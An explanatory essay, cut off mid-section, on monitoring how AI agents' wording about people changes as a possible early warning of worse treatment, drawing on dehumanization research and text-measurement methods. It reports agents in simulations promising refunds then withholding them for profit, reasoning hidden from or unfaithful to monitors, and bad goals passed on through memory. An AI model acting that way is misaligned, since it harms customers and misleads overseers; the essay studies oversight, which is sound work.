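# Changes in how an AI agent refers to humans as an early warning of attitude drift

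## What the idea claims and what would make it true

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's refund system, over many steps and often keeps a memory between sessions. Agents constantly write about people in their messages to customers and other agents and in their own working notes. One proposal for overseeing agents is to track how this wording changes over time, on the theory that an agent that begins to write about people as obstacles may soon treat them worse. The text already exists and is easy to read, but it is much less clear that changes in wording give any warning.

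In an invented example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent that keeps a note on each open case. In the first week, the agent's note on one case reads "Maria, who is waiting for a refund". Two weeks later the agent writes "ticket 4417" for the same case, and two weeks after that, "a source of friction". Maria's bank is causing the delay, and the agent has followed procedure so far.

An overseer can infer little from the notes alone. The wording has moved from a named person to an item of work to a hindrance. The agent might now give up on Maria sooner than it would have a month ago, or reading the note might lead it to do so the next time it opens the file. But someone in IT may have told the agent to stop storing customers' names, and "friction" may refer to the bank.

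Agents do neglect refunds, at least in simulation. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business. The model agreed to refund a virtual customer for an expired Snickers bar, then did not pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a later run, Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds and finished with a record average balance of $11,182. The reason quoted in the Snickers case is about money and contains nothing against the customer, so a monitor looking for hostile labels would have missed it.

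### What "attitude" means here

An attitude here is what the agent is disposed to do for or to a person across a range of situations, including some that have not come up yet. Attitude drift is a lasting change in that disposition. If the retailer's agent had drifted, it would pay later or check less carefully than it used to when given the same request under the same instructions. The term does not imply that the agent feels impatience, contempt or anything else.

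Writers on AI argued through much of 2026 over whether to describe agents in human terms at all. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, recounts that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold a July break-in by OpenAI's agents as a story of agent "civilizations", and that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called his account "dangerously misleading". Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends human terms as a tool for predicting behaviour that implies nothing about consciousness. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, would instead describe what a system does and attribute agency only to the people who use it.

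A definition based on conduct can avoid most of this. It also meets a requirement that de Wynter (2026) sets for the field in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II*. De Wynter built a small neural network inside a video game to show that the same responses could come from a substrate to which few would ascribe morals or understanding, and concluded that claims about such attributes need explicit measurement criteria. "Pays the same refund later than before" is such a criterion, unlike "has come to resent customers."

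The other half of the claim concerns human references, which are any words or phrases an agent uses to refer to a person or people. They include names, roles, pronouns, and labels such as "ticket 4417" when it stands for Maria. The extreme case is wording that likens people to animals or machines, which psychologists study as dehumanization.

It isn't always clear whether an agent is referring to a human. "Ticket 4417" may refer to the woman or only to her file. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) found that "people" often meant other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They excluded sentences that contained that word but no clearer reference to humans.

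### Where an agent writes about people

Replies to the person are the easiest text to collect and probably the least revealing, since the agent is addressing the person it describes, and developers train models to be courteous to users. The vending agent's reply, for example, promised a refund. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the visible answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, and more than 90% for two of the models. The reverse, a hint acknowledged in the answer but not in the reasoning, occurred in only 0.5% of cases. Responding to misleading hints is very different from dealing with customers, but an overseer who reads only replies is likely to face a similar gap.

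The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It can show whom the agent considered when it made a choice and whom it left out, for example if it wrote several paragraphs about postponing refunds without mentioning anyone waiting for one. This makes it the most attractive place to look, but it has been getting harder to use. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways the text can misrepresent the computation behind it. The model may settle on an answer early and write a justification afterwards. It may need the written steps to compute, even though the words do not express what it computes. Or it may hide content in word choices that look innocent. The paper also cites OpenAI's disclosure that its model GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared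 with earlier models.

An agent's reasoning can also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside the agents' reasoning in one report on misbehaving agents. When reasoning shrinks to a private shorthand, names and pronouns may well be among the first words dropped, and an overseer could mistake the brevity for coldness toward people. Some developers and researchers therefore examine the model's internal activations, for instance with persona vectors, which are directions in those activations that correspond to character traits.

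Memory notes are the best text to compare over time because the agent writes them about the same people week after week. The notes also affect the agent's later work. The agent software OpenClaw, for example, keeps a file of facts and preferences about the user and, according to OpenClaw's *User model*, loads it at the start of every session. The wording in such a file therefore becomes part of the agent's instructions, as well as evidence about the agent.

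Messages to other agents aren't addressed to a human, so an agent has less reason to be polite about the people it mentions in them. They can show whether the agent presents a person to another agent as someone to help or as a delay to work around. They can also spread. Xu and colleagues point out that other agents on an open network may reply to a claim about humans, remember it and use it again.

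### Three ways to connect words and conduct

Suppose the retailer's agent starts to neglect Maria some weeks after the note about friction. The note and the neglect could share a cause, the stored note could have caused the neglect, or the two could be unrelated. An overseer needs to know which, because rewriting the note would have a different effect in each case.

A shared cause would be some change inside the model that alters both how it writes about people and how it treats them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) produced such a change on purpose in *Social Priors*. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about AI chatbot users. Every version of the documents covered the same tasks and settings but ascribed a different motive to users. Copies trained on accounts of exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at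 most 2% for the other copies. They also sent less money to strangers than copies trained on accounts of helpful users did in a trust game, where the money a player sends is tripled and the recipient can return some of it.

So one intervention moved words and conduct in the same direction, but the two did not match closely. The suspicious copies gave low-trust answers on a questionnaire, yet still sent strangers more than the original, untrained model did. The experiment also compared separately trained copies rather than following a single agent as its wording changed over weeks of work.

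If the cause is shared, correcting the wording doesn't help Maria. It removes the symptom, so the overseer can no longer see the problem. Davies and Bearman warn of the same danger in training, where penalties on particular content in the chain of thought push a model to hide bad intentions and can leave its underlying behaviour unchanged.

When words are stored, the text itself causes the damage. This matters particularly for deployed agents because their parameters don't change unless the developer retrains or replaces the model, so anything that lasts from one session to the next must be in the text and files the agent reads. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found that an agent passed a bad goal through memory to a later, unaltered agent, which acted on it, in 18% to 58% of runs, depending on how explicitly they had set up the goal. Milder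 text also has an effect. In one case from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how remembered information about users sways an agent, the agent recommended an option called Atlas even though it acknowledged that a rival had better numbers.

These notes contained goals or preferences, which guide what an agent does. "A source of friction" is only a description, and it could affect later conduct much less.

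Correction should help here, provided it reaches all the text that matters. A partial correction can fail. *Layered Mutability* (2026) changed two sentences in an agent's description of itself, let 50 memory items build up, and then restored the original description. The agent's responses stayed nearly as far from their starting point as before the repair, which fits the explanation that the accumulated memories carried the change forward. The experiment measured distance between texts, so it is not evidence about how the agent treats people. Keeping the old phrase on file next to its replacement may not be safe either. OpenClaw advises this for preferences that have changed, with the old entry marked as superseded, but *MemSyco-Bench* includes cases where an outdated memory still influenced the answer even though the agent had recognised the newer one.

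Some changes in wording have no bearing on conduct, such as those caused by an edit to OpenClaw's *USER template* for notes about the user. In version 2026.6.9 of the software, the template had the heading "About Your Human". It included prompts about what annoys the person and what makes them laugh, and a reminder that "you're learning about a person, not building a dossier". The later version has the heading "User Model" and calls for dated commands such as "Prefer concise progress updates". An agent that follows the new template will abruptly start writing about its user in a flatter and more instrumental way. A monitor that compared the notes before and after would detect what looks like a loss of warmth, but the cause is an edit to the documentation.

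Passing circumstances can have a similar effect. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li and Acquisti (2026) classified 2,583 emails between agents running competing simulated vending businesses and labelled 12.6% of them misaligned. Receiving a misaligned email raised the odds of a misaligned reply by a factor of 1.65, and low stock raised them by a factor of 1.58. Some of those emails were presumably harmful acts themselves, so the results don't only cover harmless wording. But if language changes with the stock level, it should recover once the agent restocks, whereas attitude drift by definition lasts.

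| Connection | If the overseer corrects the wording | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | Conduct stays worse, and the signal disappears | Repeat a fixed set of test cases and compare the agent's conduct with its earlier results |
| Stored words | Conduct improves once the old text is gone from every file | Run the same case with the old note and with the new one |
| Unrelated cause | Conduct stays as it was, since it had not changed | Look for a new template, task or model version on the date of the shift |

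Rewriting the note can only show whether the stored words are affecting the agent's conduct. If the wording and the conduct share a cause, or the wording has an unrelated cause, rewriting the note won't change the conduct, and the overseer still has to find out whether it had already become worse. Causes can also combine. A model update might make an agent curter about customers, and the curt notes it then writes could keep influencing its work after the developer withdraws the update.

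### What an early warning has to do

A change in wording is useful as a warning only if it comes early enough before the bad behaviour to leave time to act. The interval between the two is the lead time. If the phrase "a source of friction" first appears on the day the agent closes Maria's case without paying, it may help explain what happened, but it comes too late to be a warning. Lead time could be ample when an agent drifts slowly over weeks, but there may be none when it forms a plan and carries it out within one session.

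The wording must also add to what the overseer can learn from the agent's actions. A retailer already knows when it paid each refund, and it would be hard to detect drift better than by counting overdue payments. For chains of thought in general, Davies and Bearman propose measuring this "uplift" by comparing how much three monitors catch: one that sees only the agent's actions, one that sees only its reasoning, and one that sees everything. The same design would work for references to humans. One monitor would get the refund log and another would get the log plus the agent's notes, to test whether the second finds more drifting agents or finds them sooner. A small gap would not by itself show that the notes are uninformative, because better monitoring of actions also narrows the gap.

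Finally, the signal has to hold across models and tasks. A ticket number is normal at a help desk but would be odd in a letter of condolence, so no single list of suspect words will work for both. Differences between models are harder to allow for. When Kumar and colleagues repeated their work on a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, most of the main results held, but one link between words and conduct did not. The copy trained on accounts of exploitative users expected slightly more money back from a stranger than the copy trained on accounts of helpful ones ($13.2 against $12.6), but sent the stranger far less ($1.1 against $3.4). With Qwen, stated expectations and transfers to strangers had differed in the same direction. A monitor calibrated on Qwen's stated expectations would therefore have ranked the two OLMo copies in the wrong order.

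## Whether dehumanizing words precede harm among people

The idea that colder wording comes before worse treatment comes from research on people, much of it about war and genocide. In some studies, psychologists describe a stranger or a group to participants and then measure how harshly they would treat that stranger or group. In others, researchers examine what people wrote before they harmed or betrayed someone. The proposed monitor relies mostly on this second kind of evidence, because an agent writes its own notes. The experiments test a slightly different effect, that of a description on the person who reads or hears it.

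### Forms of dehumanization

In *Dehumanization* (2006), Haslam distinguishes two forms of dehumanization by the part of humanness that a speaker denies. Animalistic dehumanization denies the qualities that people think separate humans from animals, such as self-control, refinement and moral sense. Speakers compare the target to apes, vermin or parasites, and usually feel disgust and contempt. Haslam finds it mainly between groups, above all in ethnic conflict.

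Mechanistic dehumanization means denying people the traits considered central to human nature, whether or not animals share them. These traits include warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of one's own. People seen as lacking them seem like objects or robots, and others usually regard them with indifference. Haslam's main examples come from medicine and technology. Critics accuse hospitals, for instance, of treating patients as standard cases. This form of dehumanization can be very mild and can occur without hostility or a rival group. In one association test that Haslam reports, people linked businesspeople with machines and artists with animals, though neither group is a usual target of prejudice.

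Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) studied how people attribute minds to others. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) summarizes this work as showing that people judge minds on two dimensions. Agency is the capacity to think in complex ways and act on purpose, and experience is the capacity to feel sensations and emotions. Denying someone's capacity to feel weakens moral concern for them most.

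The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described how people treat one another as things. Haslam lists seven components of this objectification, including instrumentality (using someone as a tool), fungibility (treating someone as interchangeable with others of the same type) and denial of subjectivity (assuming someone's feelings can be neglected). Gruenfeld and colleagues (2008) found that people in positions of power were drawn to others more by how useful those others were to a current goal.

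| Form | What the wording does | Invented example from an agent's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Animalistic framing | Likens people to animals or vermin | "Complainers are swarming the queue again" |
| Mechanistic framing | Likens people to machines, or denies them warmth and depth | "Customer is a faulty input source" |
| Denial of experience | Leaves out that people feel anything | A note on a month's delay that mentions nobody waiting |
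| Instrumental framing | Presents people only as means to the task | "Use Maria to get the bank's reference number" |

Some writers use "dehumanization" to mean a way of treating people rather than a way of seeing or describing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harms-based approach, common in feminist accounts of objectification, that defines dehumanizing people as treating them in a way that harms or diminishes their humanity. Under that definition, dehumanization can't give early warning of mistreatment, because it already is mistreatment. The psychological definitions allow for the possibility that the attitude comes first.

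### What a description does to its audience

Bandura, Underwood and Fromson (1975) tested whether a label can change what people do. Participants overheard a description of a group and then set the level of electric shocks for it. According to *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023), some participants heard that the group was "an animalistic rotten bunch" and others that it was "perceptive and understanding". Participants were more aggressive towards the group with the animal label. This evidence is unusually direct because most later studies measured opinions rather than actions.

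Enock and Over point out that the insult may have raised aggression or the compliment may have lowered it. "Rotten" is also an insult, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of comparing people to animals. In their own experiments, they wrote closely matched sentences about two fictional political parties and added words such as "rats" and "cockroaches" to the sentences about one of them. In each of two studies, 208 people in the UK read about both parties and rated their support for measures such as dissolving the party or restricting its funding. On a scale from 0 to 100, average support for harm was 58.2 with the slurs and 47.3 without them in the first study, and 50.6 with them and 42.0 without them in the second.

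The slurs led readers to rate the party's members lower on desirable qualities and higher on undesirable ones, but not to credit them with fewer uniquely human traits or emotions. In the first study, the drop in desirable traits accounted for about 55% of the variation in how much the slurs increased support for harm, and changes in perceived humanness accounted for almost none. An ordinary insult might therefore increase support for harm as much as an animal one. Enock and Over didn't test that, since their control sentences criticized the party without calling its members names.

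An agent's notes may contain no insults. The closest match to Maria's case is an experiment in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017). Participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb for $2 million. Some read that the stranger was John, a 29-year-old with brown hair and brown eyes who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Others read only that he was a man. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to break the thumb was 3.90 for John and 4.64 for the man.

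The description of John balanced good traits with bad ones, so it gave readers little reason to like him. Removing his name and a few personal details was enough to change their answers. Replacing "Maria, who is waiting for a refund" with "ticket 4417" removes very similar information.

The description made no difference when the motive was punishment. Participants who learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution gave average ratings of 4.13 for John and 4.04 for the man. Rai and colleagues conclude that dehumanization increases instrumental violence, which is done to gain something else, but not moral violence, which is done because the victim seems to deserve it. This experiment supports the contrast only weakly, because the direct test of a difference between the two motives was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

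Two surveys in the same paper strengthen it somewhat. In one, people who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals were more likely to approve of sweatshop goods and animal experiments (a correlation of −0.39 between perceived humanity and approval), but perceived humanity was unrelated to approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers (−0.01). In the other, people who saw less humanity in Iraqi civilians were more willing to approve of drone strikes that killed them, but the survey found no such link for strikes on terrorists.

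One of these results has held up in a larger sample. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated 26 online social science experiments, and 54% of the replications succeeded. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, an entry in FORRT's public atlas of replications, lists the result from Rai and colleagues among the successes. The replication had 855 participants, compared with 182 in the original, and the original sample size suggests that the repeated experiment was the one that offered money for John's thumb. Effects across the project averaged 45% of their original size, so the true difference between John and "a man" may well be smaller than the original result. The project repeated only one result per paper, so it did not retest the contrast with punishment.

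Research on attitudes toward animals gives some further support for the role of perceived feeling in harm. In *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* (2023), participants who came to see animals as more capable of experience reported weaker intentions to harm them for human benefit. The evidence is indirect because the confidence intervals for the overall differences between groups included zero.

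In all of these experiments, someone else supplied the description. An agent that opens an old note is in much the same position as the participants, because it reads about a person and then decides what to do. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether a stored note could make an agent's conduct worse, but much weaker evidence about whether a change in the agent's own wording predicts a change in its conduct.

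### What people write before they do harm

Landry and colleagues looked for such a change in the writing of perpetrators. They extracted the passages about Jews, about 57,000 words in total, from English translations of 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda dating from 1927 to 1945. They then used a word-counting program to measure how often terms for agency, such as "plan" and "think", and for experience, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", appeared in each month's text. They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces began murdering Jewish civilians indiscriminately, and estimated the trends before and after that month.

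Before July 1941, words for experience became less common in passages about Jews (p = 0.032), while words for agency showed no clear trend. Words for experience became more common in passages about other subjects from the same publications, so a general change in style does not explain the decline. Growing hostility doesn't explain it either, at least as far as word counts can measure hostility, because negative emotion words showed no trend over the same years.

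After the killing began, words for experience did not change significantly, but words for agency jumped, and terms for planning and malevolence, such as "plans" and "evil", became more frequent. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists had turned to portraying Jews as cunning enemies, perhaps to give the killers a justification. The jump is poor evidence for this, because agency words rose by almost the same amount in the passages about other subjects (0.45 against 0.47 on the program's scale). The two sets of passages diverged only afterwards, when the trend in agency words turned slightly upward in the passages about Jews and downward in the rest.

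A monitor that counted all mental-state words together might have detected the slow decline in their use before 1941, but it would have shown an apparent improvement during the genocide, when the propagandists attributed more thought and intention to their victims.

The data are also sparse. The archive had enough text for only 58 of the 210 months, and 81% of the months before July 1941 were missing, compared with 44% of those after. One person selected the passages, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They call the results suggestive. I would add that this is one case with a known outcome, and more propaganda from the same regime could not solve that problem.

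Nobody has compared it with propaganda from regimes that used similar language but did not go on to commit mass murder, so nobody knows how often such a decline would be a false alarm.

Online games of Diplomacy do offer that comparison. In this board game, players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private messages and then submit their moves simultaneously, so they can easily promise an ally support and invade instead. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) analysed 249 games with 145,000 messages. The study matched each alliance that ended in betrayal with a lasting one of similar length at a similar stage of the game, and used only messages the players sent before their last friendly act.

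The future betrayers expressed more positive sentiment than players in the matched lasting alliances, and they tended to be more polite than their victims. They also used fewer words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", than their victims did. A statistical model that combined these features with others, such as message length, distinguished seasons of play in alliances that would end in betrayal from seasons in lasting ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 52% by chance. The victims had missed the signs, since they were still helping the players who were about to attack them.

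Niculae and colleagues also tested whether wording could show when a betrayal was close. They used a model to pick out the season just before the last friendly act from all the earlier ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, was 0.31. Only 14% of the seasons were true cases, so a model that flagged every season would score about 0.25. The lead time was at least one season, which averaged about nine days of online play. Of the false alarms, 39% were merely early, falling within two seasons of the last friendly act. In the final stretch, the betrayers became even more positive but less polite.

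An overseer who watched for hostile language would have trusted the betrayers. But these messages were sent to the victim, and a betrayer may have written about the victim quite differently to a third player. Unlike the experiments on labels, the study also measured how well wording predicts individual cases. Its predictions beat chance by five percentage points.

### The dispute over cause

Several scholars doubt that perpetrators see their victims as less than human. The philosopher Kate Manne, in *Humanism: A Critique* (2016), and Johannes Lang, in *Questioning Dehumanization* (2010), a study of violence in the Nazi camps, point to deliberate degradation. Someone who enjoys humiliating a prisoner must recognize that the prisoner can feel humiliated. Rai and colleagues recount Manne's example of the gunman who attacked people in Isla Vista, California, in 2014 and described the attack as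 punishment for women who had ignored him. He was enraged because he knew that women could think, love and choose, and that they had chosen other men.

Harriet Over's *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021) extends the argument to propaganda. Nazi writers portrayed Jews as scheming and malevolent, which attributes a capable mind to them. Enock and Over note that propagandists also call their victims criminals and traitors, words that make most sense when applied to humans. They also note that propagandists use nonhuman images for their own side. The Nazi book *Der Giftpilz* compared good people to good mushrooms and bad people to poisonous ones. On this view, an animal slur expresses or spreads hatred but is weak evidence of whether the speaker believes the victims are human.

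Over also objects that standard lists of human traits leave out vices such as spite and dishonesty. If a list contains mostly good qualities, people will assign fewer of them to any group they dislike, and a researcher may mistake the dislike for a denial of humanity. The results on animal slurs fit this objection, as does the finding stated in the title of *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024).

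People may also dehumanize others to excuse harm they have done or intend to do. Rai and colleagues tested this in another experiment, in which some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10. These participants rated the stranger's humanity at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 4.46 among those who imagined no harm. The statistical evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence that the description affected willingness to break a thumb.

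Such a reversal would not necessarily prevent wording from serving as an early warning. The participants had only thought about the act, so their view of the stranger changed before any harm occurred. An agent that had begun to plan around a customer might likewise describe her differently before it acted. But if its wording changes only after the harm is done, the change gives no early warning.

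Researchers who defend the concept reply that the critics are attacking a theory nobody holds. They regard dehumanization as one of several things that make harm easier, along with reduced empathy and increased blame, and some have studied how people use it to excuse harm afterward. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (2026) accepts that trait lists can mislead. For example, people attribute fewer of the listed traits to children than to adults, but this need not mean they dehumanize children. The paper proposes studying how people reason about another person's mind. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* (2026) found no dehumanization in children's judgments of gender-nonconforming peers, but it cites earlier work in which dehumanization predicted aggression even after researchers controlled for prejudice.

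Rai and colleagues agree with the critics about revenge and punishment, but hold that dehumanization plays a causal role in harm where someone stands to gain. Fincher and colleagues objected that this view defines dehumanization too narrowly, as the failure to think about another person's mind. In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered that Fincher and colleagues did not dispute the findings and had only suggested that broader forms of dehumanization might be related to moral violence.

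Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards criminal offenders also dehumanized them more, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.37 in their first study. This is some evidence against the claim that people who want to punish prefer to see the people they punish as fully human. The correlations don't show that dehumanization made anyone more punitive.

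The critics are more convincing about harm driven by hatred, where it is so hard to separate an insult from a denial of humanity. The case that dehumanization causes harm is stronger when the victim is incidental to some other goal, and a successful replication supports it. An AI agent with a task to finish is also more likely to cause this second kind of harm, like the agent that kept a customer's refund to save money while running a simulated vending business.

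### What could apply to a system trained on human text

Of the ways words might lead to harm, the effect of a description on its reader seems most likely to apply to an AI agent. Language models learn from text in which how people describe someone often matches how they treat that person. A model could reproduce this association without feeling anything, so an agent that read about "ticket 4417" might put less effort into the case than one that read about Maria. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues makes this more plausible, because training a model on documents about exploitative users changed both its statements and its transfers of money.

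If the effect carries over to AI agents, the loss of names and personal details deserves more attention than insults, even though a privacy rule can also cause that loss.

Findings that depend on emotion are less likely to apply to AI agents. Haslam's animalistic form of dehumanization works through disgust and contempt. In Bandura's theory, dehumanization makes cruelty easier because it spares people guilt and distress at the victim's suffering. Developers train models to avoid harming people, and that restraint could weaken, but the human studies provide no evidence that it would weaken in the same way. An agent might also copy excuses from human writing without having any guilt to relieve.

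The propaganda findings also depend on a group setting. Nazi writers spent many years addressing a public about a group their movement had defined as an enemy. A customer-service agent working alone has no comparable audience or group, although agents that write to one another on a shared network could develop something closer to it. Even then, the slow decline that Landry and colleagues found is very weak evidence of how quickly an agent's wording might change.

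The pattern in Diplomacy requires a conflict of interest and a reason to hide it. An agent hiding a goal might well become warmer towards someone who could stop it, for the same strategic reason as a human player. But an agent that has merely given refunds a lower priority has nothing to hide from Maria, and its messages to her might not change.

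## Measuring how an agent refers to people

To compare an agent's notes from one month with those from the next, an overseer has to turn wording into numbers. This takes rules for labelling each reference to a person and a way to apply them to thousands of notes. Researchers developed most of the available methods to analyse newspapers, political speeches and social media posts, so their accuracy on an agent's terse working notes is uncertain.

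### A coding scheme

*Beyond the Explicit* (Assenmacher, Piot et al., 2025) sorts dehumanizing posts from Twitter and Reddit by whether they liken people to animals or to machines, and whether they do so openly or by implication. Calling someone a robot is openly mechanistic, while describing them as cold, rigid or superficial is mechanistic by implication. A scheme for a working agent needs more classes, because the agent is more likely to describe people as means or as delays than as animals. The scheme below adds these classes, with invented example sentences from the retailer's customer-service agent.

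| Class | Sentence that counts | Similar sentence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Name or role | "Maria asked about her refund again" | "The bank asked for a reference number" |
| Animalistic framing | "The vultures are back for their vouchers" | "The customer returned a cat carrier" |
| Mechanistic framing | "She emits the same complaint every morning" | "Her printer emits a burning smell" |
| Instrumental framing | "The customer matters only until we have the order number" | "Ask the customer for the order number" |
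| Obstacle framing | "Refund stalled because she keeps asking questions" | "Refund stalled because the bank's system is down" |
| Outgroup framing | "Humans always blame us, so log everything" | "We shipped the order on Monday" ("we" is the retailer) |
| Omission | "Postpone all refunds over $50 to protect the balance" | "Compress last month's log files" |

A sentence can belong to several classes at once. When "ticket 4417" stands for Maria, the coder records a human reference that has neither a name nor a role, without assuming that the agent means anything by it. Explicit comparisons also need some judgment because, as Assenmacher and colleagues point out, people call an athlete a machine as praise.

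A coder has to find an agent's references to people before classifying them, and pronouns make this difficult. In an agent's notes, "they" might refer to Maria, the bank, a group of customers or other agents, and even "people" sometimes means other agents. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested one part of this problem by asking humans and language models whether "they" was singular or plural in 174 passages from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. Knowing that "they" is singular narrows the options, but the coder still has to work out which person it refers to.

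### Counting what the agent leaves out

Six of the seven classes describe references, so an overseer can report each as a share of all references to people. The seventh, omission, leaves no reference to count. If the agent stops mentioning customers, the other six measures may improve.

Suppose that in March the agent's notes contain 200 references to people, 10 of which use obstacle framing. In May they contain only 20 references, none of them hostile. The rate of obstacle framing has fallen from 5% to zero. In each month the agent also took 60 actions that affected customers' money. In March, its reasoning before 12 of those actions mentioned nobody, and in May the number was 45. The right measure for omission therefore has actions in the denominator:

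omission rate = actions affecting people in which the reasoning mentions no person ÷ all actions affecting people

By this measure, the agent went from 20% to 75%.

The overseer should use the action log to find the actions that affect people, such as every refund, cancellation and account lock. An agent that leaves people out of its reasoning may also fail to mention that an action affects them, so searching the reasoning instead would miss the cases that matter most.

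People and models can judge fairly consistently whether something is missing from a text. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) studied factors that language models fail to mention. Its two human annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.737 when judging whether a factor appeared in the text, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Every model tested scored above 0.6 against the human verdicts, and the small GPT-4.1-mini did better than GPT-5.2-pro.

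A rising omission rate may only reflect shorter reasoning, so the overseer needs a comparison, such as how often the same reasoning mentions the account balance. If mentions of customers fall sharply while mentions of the balance hold steady, shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the change. The omission rate also depends on the kind of action, because an agent that pays 1,000 overdue refunds in one batch has no need to name anyone.

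### Word lists

The simplest automatic method is to look words up in a list. In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) applied several lists to paragraphs about LGBTQ people in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015. One list rates 20,000 English words from 0 (most unpleasant) to 1 (most pleasant), and the researchers averaged the ratings across each paragraph. The method takes little compute, and an overseer can see which words produced a low score.

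However, the average does not show whom the unpleasant words are about. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example "A violently attacked B", which would score as very negative even if the writer sympathizes with B. So they used another list that estimates how the writer views the subject and object of 900 verbs. For "attack", it gives −0.6 for the attacker and 0.23 for the victim. This list needs a verb with its subject or object, so it would miss a fragment such as "ticket 4417, refund pending".

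One measure of denial of agency uses a list of nearly 2,000 verbs. "Searched" implies a subject in control, while "waited" implies a passive one. By that standard, "Maria, who is waiting for a refund" counts as a small denial of Maria's agency, although it is the most considerate of the notes about her.

Word lists also produce many false alarms. *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language* (2024) used text from film subtitles and web forums to test a detector that combined keywords with average pleasantness. The detector found 75% of the dehumanizing passages, but only 24% of the passages it flagged were dehumanizing. After further training on labelled examples, HateBERT, a language model for detecting abuse, found only 55% of the dehumanizing passages, but 65% of the passages it flagged were dehumanizing. Keywords could produce more false alarms in an agent's logs than in film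 dialogue, because programmers routinely "kill" a "child" process and clean up "orphans" and "zombies".

### Word vectors and concept vectors

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program learns from the words appearing around it. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

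Mendelsohn and colleagues trained word embeddings on each year of the newspaper and examined the words closest to each label for a group. In 2015, the words closest to "gay" included "marriage" and "equality", while those closest to "homosexual" included "pedophilia" and "abhorrent". The newspaper used the two labels in very different contexts, even though they can refer to the same people. The same method could show whether an agent uses "customer" and "ticket" in different contexts.

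To extend the method to an idea, the researcher averages the vectors of several words for the idea, such as "vermin", "rats" and "cockroaches", into a concept vector, then measures how close a group's label is to it. *Dehumanization of LGBTQ+ Groups in Sexual Interactions with ChatGPT* (Leto, Vásquez and colleagues, 2025) builds an "object" vector from words including "it", "thing", "item" and "machine". An overseer measuring mechanistic framing would want a similar vector.

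Their results show that a neutral starting point is hard to find. In sexual prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, terms for LGBTQ+ people were farther from the object vector than "person" and "people" were. General nouns such as "person" and "thing" may appear in similar sentences, which is a more plausible explanation than that the prompts treated people in general as objects. An overseer would do better to compare "customer" with its own earlier position than with a supposedly neutral word.

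These vectors can reveal an association that builds up over thousands of sentences, even if none of them contains an insult. They can't show which sentence is responsible, and they combine all the senses of a word. Mendelsohn and colleagues had to leave "mouse" and "flea" out of their vermin vector because other meanings were more common. Their paragraphs about LGBTQ people alone contained 7.36 million words and punctuation marks, and the embeddings also drew on the rest of the newspaper. One agent's notes about one customer may run to only a few hundred words, so the method suits a large fleet of agents better than a single one.

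Newer models can produce a vector for a whole sentence, which removes some of these limits. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) compared tweets about immigration with example sentences such as "they flood in". The comparison works even when a tweet never names the people it is about. They added the result to a count of metaphorical words identified by a language model.

They then measured how often each method ranked a metaphorical tweet above a non-metaphorical one, where guessing would give 50%. Sentence vectors alone scored 62.5%, GPT-4o alone 68.4%, and the two together 73.1%. These figures count a tweet as metaphorical if at least 30% of annotators thought so. The combined method worked best on metaphors that nearly everyone recognised, reaching 86.6% when the threshold was 90% of annotators.

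### Masked words

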